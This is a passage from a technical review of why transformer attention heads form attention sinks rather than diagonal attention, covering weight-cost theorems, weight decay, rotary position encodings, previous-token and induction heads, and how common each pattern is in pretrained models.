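Súkeník and colleagues first compare the two patterns for BOS and $T$ other tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. If we leave out the usual division of the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the entries of $W_{QK}$ are then the scores between tokens.

A sink requires every token to score BOS higher than the rest by the margin $\kappa$. A matrix with $\kappa$ throughout the BOS column and zeros elsewhere does this. It has one nonzero singular value, $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$, which is also its nuclear norm. Diagonal attention requires every token to score itself highest, and a matrix with $\kappa$ along the diagonal does this. It has $T+1$ singular values of $\kappa$, so its nuclear norm is $\kappa(T+1)$.

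With 256 tokens and a target weight of 0.99, the chosen token has 255 competitors and needs a margin of about 10.1. The cost in weights is then about 162 for a sink and about 2,600 for diagonal attention. The ratio is the square root of the number of tokens, so it is 16 here and would be 64 for 4,096 tokens.

The diagonal matrix in this example is only one way to make tokens attend to themselves, and a real head may be unable to use it. In GPT-2 small, query vectors have 64 numbers, which limits $W_{QK}$ to 64 nonzero singular values. Other matrices would hardly be cheaper, though, if any two ordinary tokens $i$ and $j$ can occur in either order. When $i$ comes later it must prefer itself to $j$ by $\kappa$, and when $j$ comes later it must prefer itself to $i$ by $\kappa$. Adding these two requirements gives

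$$(x_i - x_j)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_i - x_j) \ge 2\kappa$$

Summing over all pairs of $n$ perpendicular tokens shows that the nuclear norm is at least $\kappa(n-1)$, whatever the rank of the matrix. For the 255 tokens other than BOS, this bound is about 2,570, almost as large as the nuclear norm of the simple diagonal matrix.

The sink's advantage in this example comes entirely from the factorization of $W_{QK}$ into queries and keys. The matrices for the two patterns each contain $\kappa$ 256 times, in one column for the sink and along the diagonal for diagonal attention, so their squared entries have the same sum. A model that stored $W_{QK}$ as a single matrix and penalized its squared entries would penalize the two patterns equally.

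### Useful and harmful updates

The query-key matrix is only part of the cost of diagonal attention. The head also adds $W_{VO}x_i$ to the dormant token's vector, whereas a sink that contributes nothing leaves that vector unchanged.

If later layers can use this update, diagonal attention provides it with almost no additional weights, since the head already needs $W_{VO}$ for the tokens on which it does its main job. A block with a sink has to produce the same update in its MLP. It then needs fewer weights in $W_{QK}$ but more in the MLP, so either pattern could require fewer weights overall.

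The update can also be harmful, because $W_{VO}x_i$ must be useful to the other tokens that attend to token $i$, as with the apostrophe in Gemma's apostrophe head. In that case, diagonal attention would make predictions worse even if it needed smaller weights. The MLP could learn to subtract the unwanted vector, but then the block with diagonal attention would need the extra weights, not the block with the sink. The sink is clearly preferable here, and it is the only option under the conditions of Proposition 6.1 if the head must write exactly zero.

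Súkeník and colleagues prove their cost theorems only for useful updates, a case where neither pattern has an obvious advantage. They don't measure how often real heads' updates are useful, and they leave open whether diagonal attention is useful for predicting text. Elhage and colleagues describe deleting heads, which suggests that some of these updates are useful.

### The cost of copying the preceding token

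Theorem 7.1 compares the patterns in a single transformer block with one attention head and an MLP. The task is the copying half of bigram-backcopy. There are $D$ kinds of dormant token and $C$ kinds of copy-paste token, and each token's vector is the sum of a direction for its kind and a direction for its position. The first token after BOS is always dormant, and later tokens can come in any order. The block must leave BOS unchanged, double the vector of each dormant token, and add the preceding token's vector to each copy-paste token.

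Copy-paste tokens attend to their predecessor under both patterns. Dormant tokens attend to BOS in the sink version and to themselves in the diagonal version. The task favors diagonal attention, because the same $W_{VO}$ that copies the predecessor also doubles a dormant token's vector, so the MLP can stay at zero. With a sink, the MLP must add the token's vector on dormant tokens and nothing on the others.

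The theorem makes two assumptions about the position vectors, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to the directions for the kinds of token:

- They span $r$ dimensions and are spread fairly evenly over them. The constant $B \ge 1$ limits how uneven the spread can be.
- One linear map can pick out the predecessor at every position. It gives the preceding position a score of 1 and every other visible position at most $1-\gamma$, and its nuclear norm is at most $Lr$.

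The cost is the sum of the squared weights in the head and the MLP. With $d$ for the length of a token's vector and $m$ for the smaller of $C$ and $D$, some block with a sink costs at most

$$U_{\text{sink}} = \frac{2\kappa}{\sqrt d}\left[\frac{2Lr}{\gamma} + \sqrt{2D}\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)\right] + (5+25C)(r+D) + 27C$$

and every block with diagonal attention costs at least

$$L_{\text{diag}} = 2\sqrt{\tfrac23}\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{m\,r\,(T-1)(T-2)}{dB}}$$

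If $U_{\text{sink}}$ is smaller than $L_{\text{diag}}$, the sink has a lower cost in weights than diagonal attention. The text length $T$ appears explicitly only in the diagonal bound. It can affect the sink's cost only through the constants that describe the position vectors.

Diagonal attention requires large weights because the head has to treat neighboring positions differently for dormant and copy-paste tokens. Suppose the same token stands at positions $t-1$ and $t$. The later copy must prefer position $t$ if the token is dormant, and position $t-1$ if it is a copy-paste token. In both cases, the two tokens to choose from differ only in their position vectors. Compared with a copy-paste query, a dormant query must therefore raise the score of position $t$ relative to position $t-1$ by a fixed amount. This holds for every $t$ from 3 to $T$, so the increases add up. In a text of 1,000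 tokens, the score of the last position must rise by 998 times that amount relative to position 2, which requires large weights. A dormant token that attends to a sink needs only a fixed preference for BOS.

#### Growth with the length of the text

The sink's cost grows faster with $T$ when the model has fewer dimensions in which to tell positions apart. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, with position vectors made of sines and cosines and a width $d$ that grows in proportion to $\log T$, the sink's cost grows at most like $\log T$, while the cost of the lowest-cost diagonal solution grows in proportion to $T$. If the width is fixed, the cost of any solution must grow at least like a small power of $T$, because a fixed number of dimensions can hold only so many distinguishable positions. For the sink, a large enough fixed width can make that power as small as desired, but the cost of diagonal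 attention still grows in proportion to $T$.

These results keep the margin $\kappa$ fixed, although a softmax needs a larger margin in longer texts. A larger margin raises both bounds, but the bound for diagonal attention rises faster because all of it is proportional to $\kappa$.

The bounds are loose. With $d = 100$, $r = 88$, $\kappa = 10$, $B = 3$, $L = 1$, $\gamma = 1/2$, and five kinds of dormant token and five of copy-paste token, the sink bound is about 12,900. The diagonal bound exceeds it only in texts longer than about 660 tokens. The MLP accounts for 93% of the sink bound. Its hidden units need large weights to switch off completely on copy-paste tokens, and training may well find a solution with smaller weights.

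With a larger width, sequences must be longer before the theorem guarantees that a sink needs smaller weights overall than diagonal attention. The attention weights can shrink because the token vectors are longer, but the MLP weights must stay the same size. With a width of 4,096 and everything else unchanged, the guarantee holds from about 4,000 tokens.

The theorem's cost also excludes the MLP's biases. Including them would add $(r+D+1)d/2$ to the sink bound, which is 4,700 at a width of 100 and about 193,000 at a width of 4,096. At the larger width, the guarantee would start only at about 66,000 tokens. These figures apply to the particular MLP in the proof, and a different one might not need such large biases.

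The diagonal bound may be too strict as well. It relies on pairs of adjacent identical tokens, where the head must choose the later copy. A dormant token that attended to the earlier copy would fetch the same content apart from the position, so this mistake would often do little harm in a real head. The theorem also requires all dormant tokens to follow the same pattern, though a trained head could have some attend to BOS and others to themselves.

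#### Costs of trained blocks

Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks on this task with each pattern and measured their total cost, again with five kinds of each token. The rank of the position vectors rose with the length of the text up to 100 and then stayed fixed. They estimated the power of $T$ at which each cost grew:

| Text length | Sink | Diagonal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 0.85 | 1.87 |
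| Over 100 tokens | 0.09 | 0.94 |

In the longer texts, doubling the length therefore raised the sink's cost by about 6% and the cost of diagonal attention by about 92%. These increases are close to the 0% and 100% that follow from the predicted powers of 0 and 1. Súkeník and colleagues attribute the small deviations to the limited range of sizes and to using the same number of training steps and learning rate for every length.

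The paper does not comment on the measured exponent of 1.87 for diagonal attention in short texts. The lower bound grows there with an exponent of at most 1.5, so the measured cost rose faster than the theorem requires. This is consistent with a lower bound, but the theorem does not explain the faster growth.

### The cost of telling similar tokens apart

Theorem 7.2 covers a more general task in which a token collects information from a group of earlier tokens. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of the last token of a word, which gathers information from the earlier pieces of that word. Each piece has a component that marks it as part of the word and another that identifies which piece it is.

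In the formal version, there are $C$ groups of dormant tokens, each with its own collector token. A dormant token's vector combines a direction shared by its group with an individual part, which makes up a fraction $\delta$ of the vector's length. The block must roughly double each dormant token's vector and add to each collector roughly the average of the dormant tokens from its group that have already appeared. Each collector is matched to its group by the shared direction alone.

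If the directions for BOS, the groups and the collectors are nearly perpendicular, $\delta$ is at most 1/2 and the block may miss its targets by between 5% and 25%, a sink is cheaper whenever

$$\frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d} \;>\; 5\,(C + r_\eta) + 12\,C\cdot\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}$$

The right side is an upper bound on the cost of the sink. The first term comes from $W_{VO}$ and the MLP, which have to handle the group directions and the $r_\eta$ dimensions that the individual parts span. The second term comes from the attention pattern.

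The left side is a lower bound on the cost of diagonal attention. For a dormant token to attend to itself, its score with itself must be higher than its scores with the other members of its group, which differ from it only in their individual parts. Because both the query and the key contain the individual part, the difference in score is proportional to $\delta^2$. If the individual part is 10% of a vector's length, the head has to magnify this difference a hundred times as much as it would for tokens that share nothing. A sink does not require the head to distinguish between members of a group.

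The effective rank $r_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions the head must magnify. It is the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_D$ divided by the largest one, where the matrix $\Sigma_D$ adds up the differences between members of the same group that can occur in either order. It is 21 if the differences are equally large in 21 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one direction. In the latter case, a few large weights are enough to separate the tokens.

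Suppose there are three groups of eight dormant tokens, and the tokens' individual parts are equally far apart within each group. Then $r_\eta$ and $r_{\text{eff}}$ are both 21. With a margin of 10 and a width of 100, the theorem guarantees that the sink needs smaller weights than diagonal attention if the individual parts make up less than about 37% of the vectors' length. At a width of 4,096, the limit is about 16%.

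The proof adds up the same pairs of requirements as the argument for the 256 perpendicular tokens. It works only if both orders of each pair occur in the data. If one token always came before another, only one of the pair's two requirements would remain, and the head could satisfy it with smaller weights.

Súkeník and colleagues also trained blocks on this task, with three groups, 50 tokens and a width of 100, and varied $\delta$ and the number of dormant tokens per group. The cost of diagonal attention rose with $r_{\text{eff}}/\delta^2$, but the sink's cost did not depend on it. They describe the rise as log-linear. Their lower bound is proportional to this ratio, so they presumably mean a straight line on logarithmic axes.

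### When diagonal attention might be cheaper

Both theorems give conditions under which the sink wins, but neither shows that diagonal attention wins when the conditions fail. That would take an upper bound on diagonal attention that is smaller than a lower bound on the sink. Theorem D.4 provides bounds of all four kinds for the task with groups:

| Pattern | Costs at least | Can cost as little as, or less than |
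|---|---|---|
| Sink | $\dfrac{\kappa C}{2\sqrt d}$ | $12\dfrac{\kappa C}{\sqrt d} + 5(r_\eta + C)$ |
| Diagonal attention | $\dfrac{\kappa\, r_{\text{eff}}}{\delta^2\sqrt d} + \dfrac{\kappa C}{2\sqrt d}$ | $13\dfrac{\kappa C}{\sqrt d} + \dfrac{4\kappa\sqrt d}{\Delta}\,r_\eta + 3(r_\eta + C)$ |

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest squared distance between a dormant token and another from its group that can come before it.

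These bounds can never show that diagonal attention needs smaller weights than a sink, because the first term of the upper bound on diagonal attention, $13\kappa C/\sqrt d$, is already 26 times the lower bound on the sink. The lower bound includes only the attention weights that the collectors need and leaves out the MLP, which probably accounts for the largest share of the sink's weights in a wide model. Súkeník and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound should also have a term proportional to $r_\eta + C$, but they haven't proved it. If the bound on diagonal attention stays the same, the constant on that term would have to be larger than 3 to show that diagonal attention needs smaller weights, and the sink they construct has a constant of 5.

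The upper bounds suggest that diagonal attention might have a lower cost than the sink in wide blocks. For the same three groups of eight, with individual parts that make up half of each vector's length, the upper bounds at a width of 100 are about 156 for the sink and 258 for diagonal attention. At a width of 4,096, they are about 126 and 101. In the wide block, the attention weights add little to the cost, and diagonal attention avoids the MLP weights that the sink needs. This reversal is only suggestive, because either pattern might have a solution with a cost far below its upper bound. Still, the sink's lower cost in small blocks may not carry over to heads in large models that can use the diagonal update.

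Most current language models also use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to position instead of adding position vectors. Súkeník and colleagues outline how their argument might extend to these models but leave a rigorous comparison of the costs to future work.

### Whether this cost shapes real models

The cost argument applies to real models only if their weight decay behaves like a nuclear-norm penalty and is strong enough to affect which pattern a head learns. There is fairly good evidence that it behaves like one. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B, the squared weights were split almost evenly between queries and keys, as the identity requires when the sum of squares is the smallest possible for a given product. Across all heads and layers, half the sum of squares almost exactly matched the nuclear norm of the product.

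This agreement was not guaranteed, because language models are usually trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that AdamW settles at the same points as a penalized loss with a different penalty strength, but only under simplifying assumptions.

#### Weight decay and rank

Researchers agree less about how strong the effect is. One measure is what Kobayashi and colleagues call the pseudo-rank, the fraction of a matrix's singular values, counted from the largest, needed to make up 95% of their sum. They trained models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and varied the weight decay in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both $W_{QK}$ and $W_{VO}$, and even the common setting of 0.1 had a noticeable effect. Models trained with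 0.1 also made the best predictions at each of the five settings tried for the MLPs, though by small margins.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on larger models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* and found a weaker effect. They trained OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Stronger decay again lowered the rank, but at the default decay of 0.1 the attention matrices stayed close to full rank, as they did in the fully trained public version of the model. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of $W_{QK}$ and left $W_{VO}$ at nearly full rank.

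The effect may also depend on details of training. When Han and colleagues trained the same model for seven times as long with a different learning-rate schedule, the default decay produced lower ranks. They suspect the schedule was the cause, because the public model trained for about 20 times as long as this one and remained near full rank.

The near-full ranks are a problem for a simple version of the cost argument, because if the usual weight decay leaves most of the small singular values in place, it may not be strong enough to discourage diagonal attention either. But the pseudo-rank is a poor test of whether a head has a sink. Suppose a head has one singular value of 162, as in the 256-token example, and 127 others of 1 each. A single direction then accounts for more than half of the total, but it takes 114 of the 128 values to reach 95%, so the pseudo-rank is 0.89 and the head looks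 almost full-rank.

Han and colleagues also report averages over the heads in a layer. A head that sends dormant tokens to a sink still has to attend to the right tokens when it is active, which may take many directions. Their result shows that the default decay does not compress $W_{QK}$ as a whole, but not how much a head would gain by switching from one pattern to the other.

#### When the penalty stops favoring low rank

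The identity applies only to the pair of query and key matrices with the smallest weights. Many other pairs give the same product with slightly larger weights, and their number matters if training behaves like random sampling. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) accounts for them by drawing the entries of both matrices from a normal distribution, the statistical counterpart of weight decay, and calculating how improbable each product is.

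The resulting penalty on $W_{QK}$ depends on the size of its singular values. For large ones, it is proportional to their sum, which is the nuclear norm. For small ones, it is proportional to the sum of their squares, and the sink loses its advantage in the 256-token example. With $d_k$ for the length of the query vectors, Lavie and colleagues estimate the ratio of a typical singular value to the value at which the penalty changes from one form to the other:

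$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{typical}}}{\sigma_*} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{d_k}}$$

In GPT-2 small, with token vectors of 768 numbers and query vectors of 64, this is about 7, so typical singular values are well within the range where the nuclear norm is a good description. The same holds for any model whose query vectors have far fewer numbers than its token vectors, as in most language models. The squared penalty would dominate only if the query vectors had far more numbers than the token vectors.

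An exception occurs when the token vectors and the query vectors both have many more entries than the text has tokens. Lavie and colleagues show that the attention scores then have the same probability distribution as in a model that stores $W_{QK}$ as a single matrix. This exception rarely applies to language models, because they usually read texts with far more tokens than a head's query vector has entries.

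Gradient descent may favor query-key products with a small nuclear norm even without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Lavie and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference in one-layer softmax attention with separate query and key matrices. If it also occurs in deep models, the sink could have an advantage even where weight decay is weak.

A more direct test would be to train the same language model with several strengths of weight decay and count the heads that use a sink or diagonal attention. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) and Han and colleagues trained suitable sets of models, but they report the ranks of the attention matrices, not the heads' attention patterns.

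## How position encodings produce diagonal and previous-token heads

The cost theorems apply to models that add a position vector to each token's vector. Most current language models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which lets a head attend to the current token, or the one before it, without comparing content. Diagonal attention may therefore need much smaller weights in these models than the theorems imply.

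### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE splits each head's query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, it rotates the arrow for pair $m$ by the angle $i\,g_m$, where $g_m$ is the fixed frequency of that pair.

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If the query turns by $i\,g_m$ and the key by $j\,g_m$, the angle changes by an amount that depends only on the distance $r = i - j$. The score is then

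$$s(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m \|q_m\|\,\|k_m\|\cos(\varphi_m - r\,g_m)$$

where $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query arrow to the key arrow before rotation. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so it affects where a head attends but not what an attended token contributes.

The frequencies fall steadily from one pair to the next. With the usual settings, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 60,000 tokens.

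Suppose that a head uses two pairs, with frequencies of 1 and 0.5, and that all its queries and keys are the same vector before rotation. If the product of the arrow lengths is 10 in each pair, the scores (without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) are:

| Distance | Fast pair | Slower pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −9.9 | 0.7 | −9.2 |
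| 6 | 9.6 | −9.9 | −0.3 |

In a text of seven tokens, the last token gives itself 99.7% of its attention. With the fast pair alone, the token six places back would score almost as high as the last token itself, and with the slower pair alone, the neighboring token's score would be only slightly lower. At distance 13, both pairs are close to a whole number of turns and their total is back at 18.8, so longer texts require more frequencies.

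Rotating each key arrow forward by the angle its pair turns per position is enough to produce a previous-token head. The preceding token then scores 20, while the current token and the token two places back each score 14.2.

### The theorem and its limits

Barbero and colleagues (2024) prove that this construction works in general. For any maximum text length and any attention weight below 1, a head with RoPE can give at least that weight to the current token at every position, and another can do the same for the preceding token. A similar construction makes the score peak at any chosen distance, which contradicts the common belief that RoPE necessarily makes attention fade with distance.

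They also prove that a single head without position encoding cannot produce either pattern. In the text BOS, $x$, $x$, the two copies of $x$ have the same key, so they get the same score and neither can receive more than half of the attention.

This failure may not matter for diagonal attention, because identical copies of a token also contribute identical vectors. It does matter for previous-token attention, because without position information the scores can't depend on which token came immediately before. Later layers can get position information from the causal mask, but Gemma 7B has both kinds of head in its first layer, where no earlier layer could have supplied it.

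The theorem does not show that the weights are small. Its proof uses a single pair and relies on steps of 1 radian never adding up to an exact number of turns. But 44 steps miss seven full turns by only 0.018 radians. If a head used only this pair, the product of its arrow lengths would have to be about 64,000 for the current token's score to exceed that of the token 44 places back by 10. Real heads can combine many pairs, and in one of Gemma's diagonal heads no arrow was longer than about 10.

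### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

A score can't exceed the product of the query and key lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and reaches this limit only if the rotated vectors point in the same direction. Barbero and colleagues used the limit to test whether Gemma had learned their construction. Across a few tokens, a token's score with itself reached roughly 70% to 80% of the limit in a diagonal head in the first layer, and 80% to 90% in a diagonal head in the last layer. A token's score with itself usually exceeded its score with the preceding token by more than 30.

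The evidence for the previous-token construction is weaker. In a previous-token head in the first layer, the preceding token's score reached only 18% to 45% of the limit, though it exceeded the current token's score by 11 to 30. Barbero and colleagues expected the score to fall further below the limit in this case because the head also has to learn the one-step rotation.

This test shows that a token's query matches its own key, which would also be true if the head recognized the token's content. The construction also requires all tokens to share nearly the same query and key direction, which the test does not show. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) provides evidence of this for heads that attend at a fixed distance, in models including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Before rotation, their queries and keys are close to rank one, so they lie nearly along a single direction. Removing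 frequencies from the scores also showed that the fast and medium pairs matter more to these heads than the slow ones.

A sink can use the slow pairs instead. In Gemma's apostrophe head, one pair turns by only 0.0002 radians per token. Before scaling, it adds about 25 to the score of BOS and subtracts about 85 from the scores of ordinary tokens. When the score formula is applied to the arrows that Barbero and colleagues report, this pair's contribution stays between 21 and 34 for BOS and at about −85 or lower for ordinary tokens throughout Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. At around 12,000 tokens, distant ordinary tokens would start to outscore BOS in this pair. Barbero and colleagues also expect the mechanism to break in long enough texts.

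### Previous-token heads under other encodings

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compares previous-token heads in seven models. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B add learned position vectors. BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B use RoPE, although the Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each query and key.

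For every head, Li calculated how much of the total size of $W_{QK}$'s eigenvalues is imaginary. A large imaginary share means the matrix has a strong rotational component. In the RoPE models, the median share for each model's five strongest previous-token heads was between the 79th and 89th percentiles of all its heads, compared with the 14th to 26th in the other four models.

This agrees with how the encodings work. With learned position vectors, a head can match neighboring positions directly, and ALiBi favors nearby tokens independently of $W_{QK}$. The two groups did not overlap, but seven models are a small sample, and only one uses ALiBi.

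Under RoPE, previous-token heads usually rely on rotation, but they can also form in other ways. Li trained small two-layer models while penalizing the part of the RoPE scores that distinguishes one step back from one step ahead. Previous-token heads still formed, and the models took only about 1.4 times as long to learn the task. Heads don't need this part because the causal mask already hides the token ahead.

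### Norms and the role of a frequency

Barbero and colleagues judged how much Gemma uses each frequency by the average length of its arrows. The slow pairs had the longest arrows, so the researchers concluded that Gemma mostly uses these pairs, probably to match content. But arrow length only sets an upper limit on how much a pair can add to a score. A pair with long arrows might add nearly the same amount to every visible token's score, which would barely change the attention weights after the softmax.

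In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) measured the effect on the attention weights instead. They removed one pair's contribution from a head's scores and recorded how much the weights changed. They then restored the pair but cancelled its rotation, which isolates the effect of position. In Gemma 7B, the weights depended most on position around pairs 110 to 120 of 128. These are among the slow pairs that Barbero and colleagues associated with content.

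*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also found that norms are a poor guide to importance. Zeroing the 16 slowest of 128 RoPE dimensions in all heads reduced recall to 0.885, while zeroing the 16 with the largest norms left it at 1.00. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) instead measures how much each frequency contributes to the attention score, and still finds that the frequencies are used unevenly. This unevenness develops during training and is stable across kinds of text.

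The criticism mainly affects the claim that slow pairs carry content. It affects the account of diagonal and previous-token heads less, because experiments that removed frequencies from the scores also support that account.

### What diagonal attention costs under RoPE

Diagonal attention was demanding in the earlier comparison largely because the head had to tell tokens apart by content. A head that uses position to attend from each token to itself doesn't have to do this. Neither Barbero and colleagues nor Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much this reduces the demands on the head, so the following estimate is an inference from their results.

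Take BOS and 255 other tokens with vectors of length 1, and again require a margin of 10.1. This time, the ordinary tokens share a direction that accounts for a component of 0.5 in each vector, and they are otherwise perpendicular to each other and to BOS. The head can use the shared direction to give every token the same query and key. Suppose it spreads them over enough fast pairs that the average cosine is at most 0.8 at every distance other than zero. Half the sum of the squared query and key weights, which is comparable to the nuclear norm, is then:

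| Pattern | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 10.1 / 0.5 | about 20 |
| Diagonal attention by position | 10.1 / (0.5² × 0.2) | about 200 |
| Diagonal attention by content | at least 10.1 × 254 / 0.75 | at least 3,400 |

The sink still has the smallest query-key weights, but when diagonal attention relies on position, the sink's advantage no longer grows with the number of different tokens. If the diagonal update is useful, it could make up for the remaining difference by reducing the weights needed in the MLP.

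The estimate depends heavily on the vectors sharing a direction. If all 255 vectors were perpendicular, they could not all have a component larger than about 0.06 along any one direction, and finding the current token by position would be less efficient than finding it by content. Token vectors in trained models usually have similar directions, which favors the position-based solution.

RoPE may also remove the need for weights to grow with text length when a head copies the preceding token. The weights grew because the head had to raise the scores of successive positions step by step. With RoPE, the head can instead give dormant tokens one query and copy-paste tokens the same query rotated back by one position. The weights that produce these two queries need not grow in proportion to text length, as long as the RoPE frequencies keep different distances distinguishable. This is also an inference,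 and no one has proved a matching bound for trained models.

#### Why the existing proof does not settle the question

Súkeník and colleagues outline an extension to RoPE in which they treat the same token at two positions as two different vectors, each rotated for its position. They then rewrite the head as if it had separate query and key matrices at every position, each a rotated copy of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ with the same sum of squared weights. The costs of the value-output matrix and the MLP stay the same because RoPE does not affect them.

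But all these copies must come from a single $W_Q$ and a single $W_K$. A sink might need only small weights at each position taken separately, yet the matrices that work for one position might not work for another. Súkeník and colleagues have no general bound on how much larger the weights must be for one pair to work at every position, so they can't guarantee that small weights are enough.

The lower bound for diagonal attention is also incomplete because its original proof does not account for RoPE. The proof adds the requirements of two tokens to get a condition on the difference between their vectors. Under RoPE, a token's score with itself involves no relative rotation, but its score with the other token does, so the sum no longer reduces to that difference. A head can use rotation to separate even two copies of the same token, which have identical content.

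The new condition approaches the old one if rotation changes the vectors only slightly within a group of dormant tokens. This is plausible for slowly rotating pairs at short distances. Gemma's diagonal heads rely on quickly rotating pairs, so even a completed proof along these lines might not apply to them.

### When local attention fetches something useful

If the model doesn't use the content of neighboring tokens, local attention serves only to ignore distant ones. The attention weights can't show whether the model uses that content.

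Shi and colleagues measure local attention as the share of a head's attention that falls on the latest 128 tokens, leaving out the first token. The heads in the first and last layers of Qwen3-4B scored highly, but a head's score had no clear relation to the frequencies it depended on. Because the score leaves out the first token, a head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink at that token can still count as strongly local.

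Induction is the clearest example of useful local attention. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the current token is "Ada", the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely next token. It can find "Lovelace" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded in that token's residual stream that "Ada" came before it. The induction head matches this record with the current token.

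Li found this connection in the weights by comparing what each earlier head writes with what an induction head's $W_{QK}$ reads. For three induction heads in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-410m, the model's main previous-token head ranked first among the 60 to 176 earlier heads. In Pythia's training, previous-token attention rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction appeared in the same period.

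Li also removed the direction-dependent part of RoPE from one head at a time. In each of the three RoPE models, the most damaging removal was in one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

| Model | Loss on repeated text before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Changing the other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job. A head's previous-token pattern therefore doesn't show that the model depends on that head.

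Súkeník and colleagues point out that heads that divide their attention between BOS and the preceding token can also supply induction heads.

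## How often each pattern appears in pretrained models

Attention sinks appear to be far more common than diagonal attention in pretrained models. In Llama 3.1-8B, more than 90% of heads are classified as sink heads and fewer than 1% as diagonal. But such percentages depend on the cut-off used to classify heads, the length of the text and whether it begins with BOS. Most studies also count only one of the two patterns.

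### Measuring sinks and diagonal attention

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a measure of sinks that later studies have adopted. For each head, they average the attention weight that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens of a text, including itself:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds a threshold, and a model's score is the share of its heads that are sink heads. Gu and colleagues use texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3. They say there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict without being too sensitive to text length.

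In a very short text, a head can pass the threshold without favoring the first token. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 from the first query, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third, and so on. These weights average 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.34 over 8 tokens, which is above the threshold. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and calls for measures that take length into account.

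Long texts have the opposite effect. Suppose a head always scores the first token 5 points above every other token. Its average weight on the first token is then 0.83 over 64 tokens and 0.20 over 2,048, so it would count as a sink head in the short text but not in the long one. Gu and colleagues found that their measure tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a high threshold.

Súkeník and colleagues measure diagonal attention similarly, as the average share of a head's attention that tokens give to themselves. Both averages can hide what happens at individual tokens. A head that gives BOS 40% of its attention at every token has the same average as one that gives BOS all of its attention at 40% of tokens and none at the rest, but only the second head ever ignores every token except BOS.

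### Sink, diagonal and mixed heads

Súkeník and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. On the texts that they used to test the conditions of their proofs, they counted diagonal heads as well as the mixed heads mentioned earlier:

| Model | Diagonal heads (at least 40% of attention on the token itself) | Mixed heads (at least 60% on BOS and the preceding token together) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 16% |
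| GPT-2 medium | 6% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.6% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.5% | 21% |

The paper doesn't report the share of sink heads, but one of its remarks puts a bound on that share for Llama 3.1-8B. Diagonal heads are rare overall, at 0.6% of all heads, but they make up more than 10% of the heads that are not sinks. Fewer than 6% of heads are therefore not sinks, and more than 94% give BOS at least 40% of their attention. The model has 1,024 heads, so about six are diagonal and at most about sixty lack a sink.

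If 13% of Llama's heads are mixed and fewer than 6% lack a sink, at least 7% must be both mixed heads and sink heads, so adding the categories together would count many heads twice. The exact rule for mixed heads is also unclear, because Súkeník and colleagues give two different minimums for the smaller part. One is 10% of the head's attention. The other is a tenth of the two parts' combined attention, which would allow a minimum as low as 6% of the head's attention.

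*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives a very different impression of how common diagonal attention is. It classifies the 30 heads that its method for finding important heads ranks highest in each of three small models:

| Main target of attention | 124M model trained on FineWeb | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| The preceding token | 9 | 9 | 14 |
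| The first token | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The remaining heads are induction heads or unclassified. Heads that attend to the current token outnumber sink heads in all three models. But these counts cover only selected heads, and in a longer list of the top 80 heads of Pythia-410M, 20 attend to the first token and 18 to the current token. Kiya and colleagues found sinks in 73% of the heads of the larger Pythia-1B, so most sink heads probably rank too low to appear in such lists.

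### Sinks in different models and texts

Gu and colleagues found sinks in every family of language models they tested, down to Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. They also replaced ordinary text with random tokens, and then with a single token repeated throughout:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
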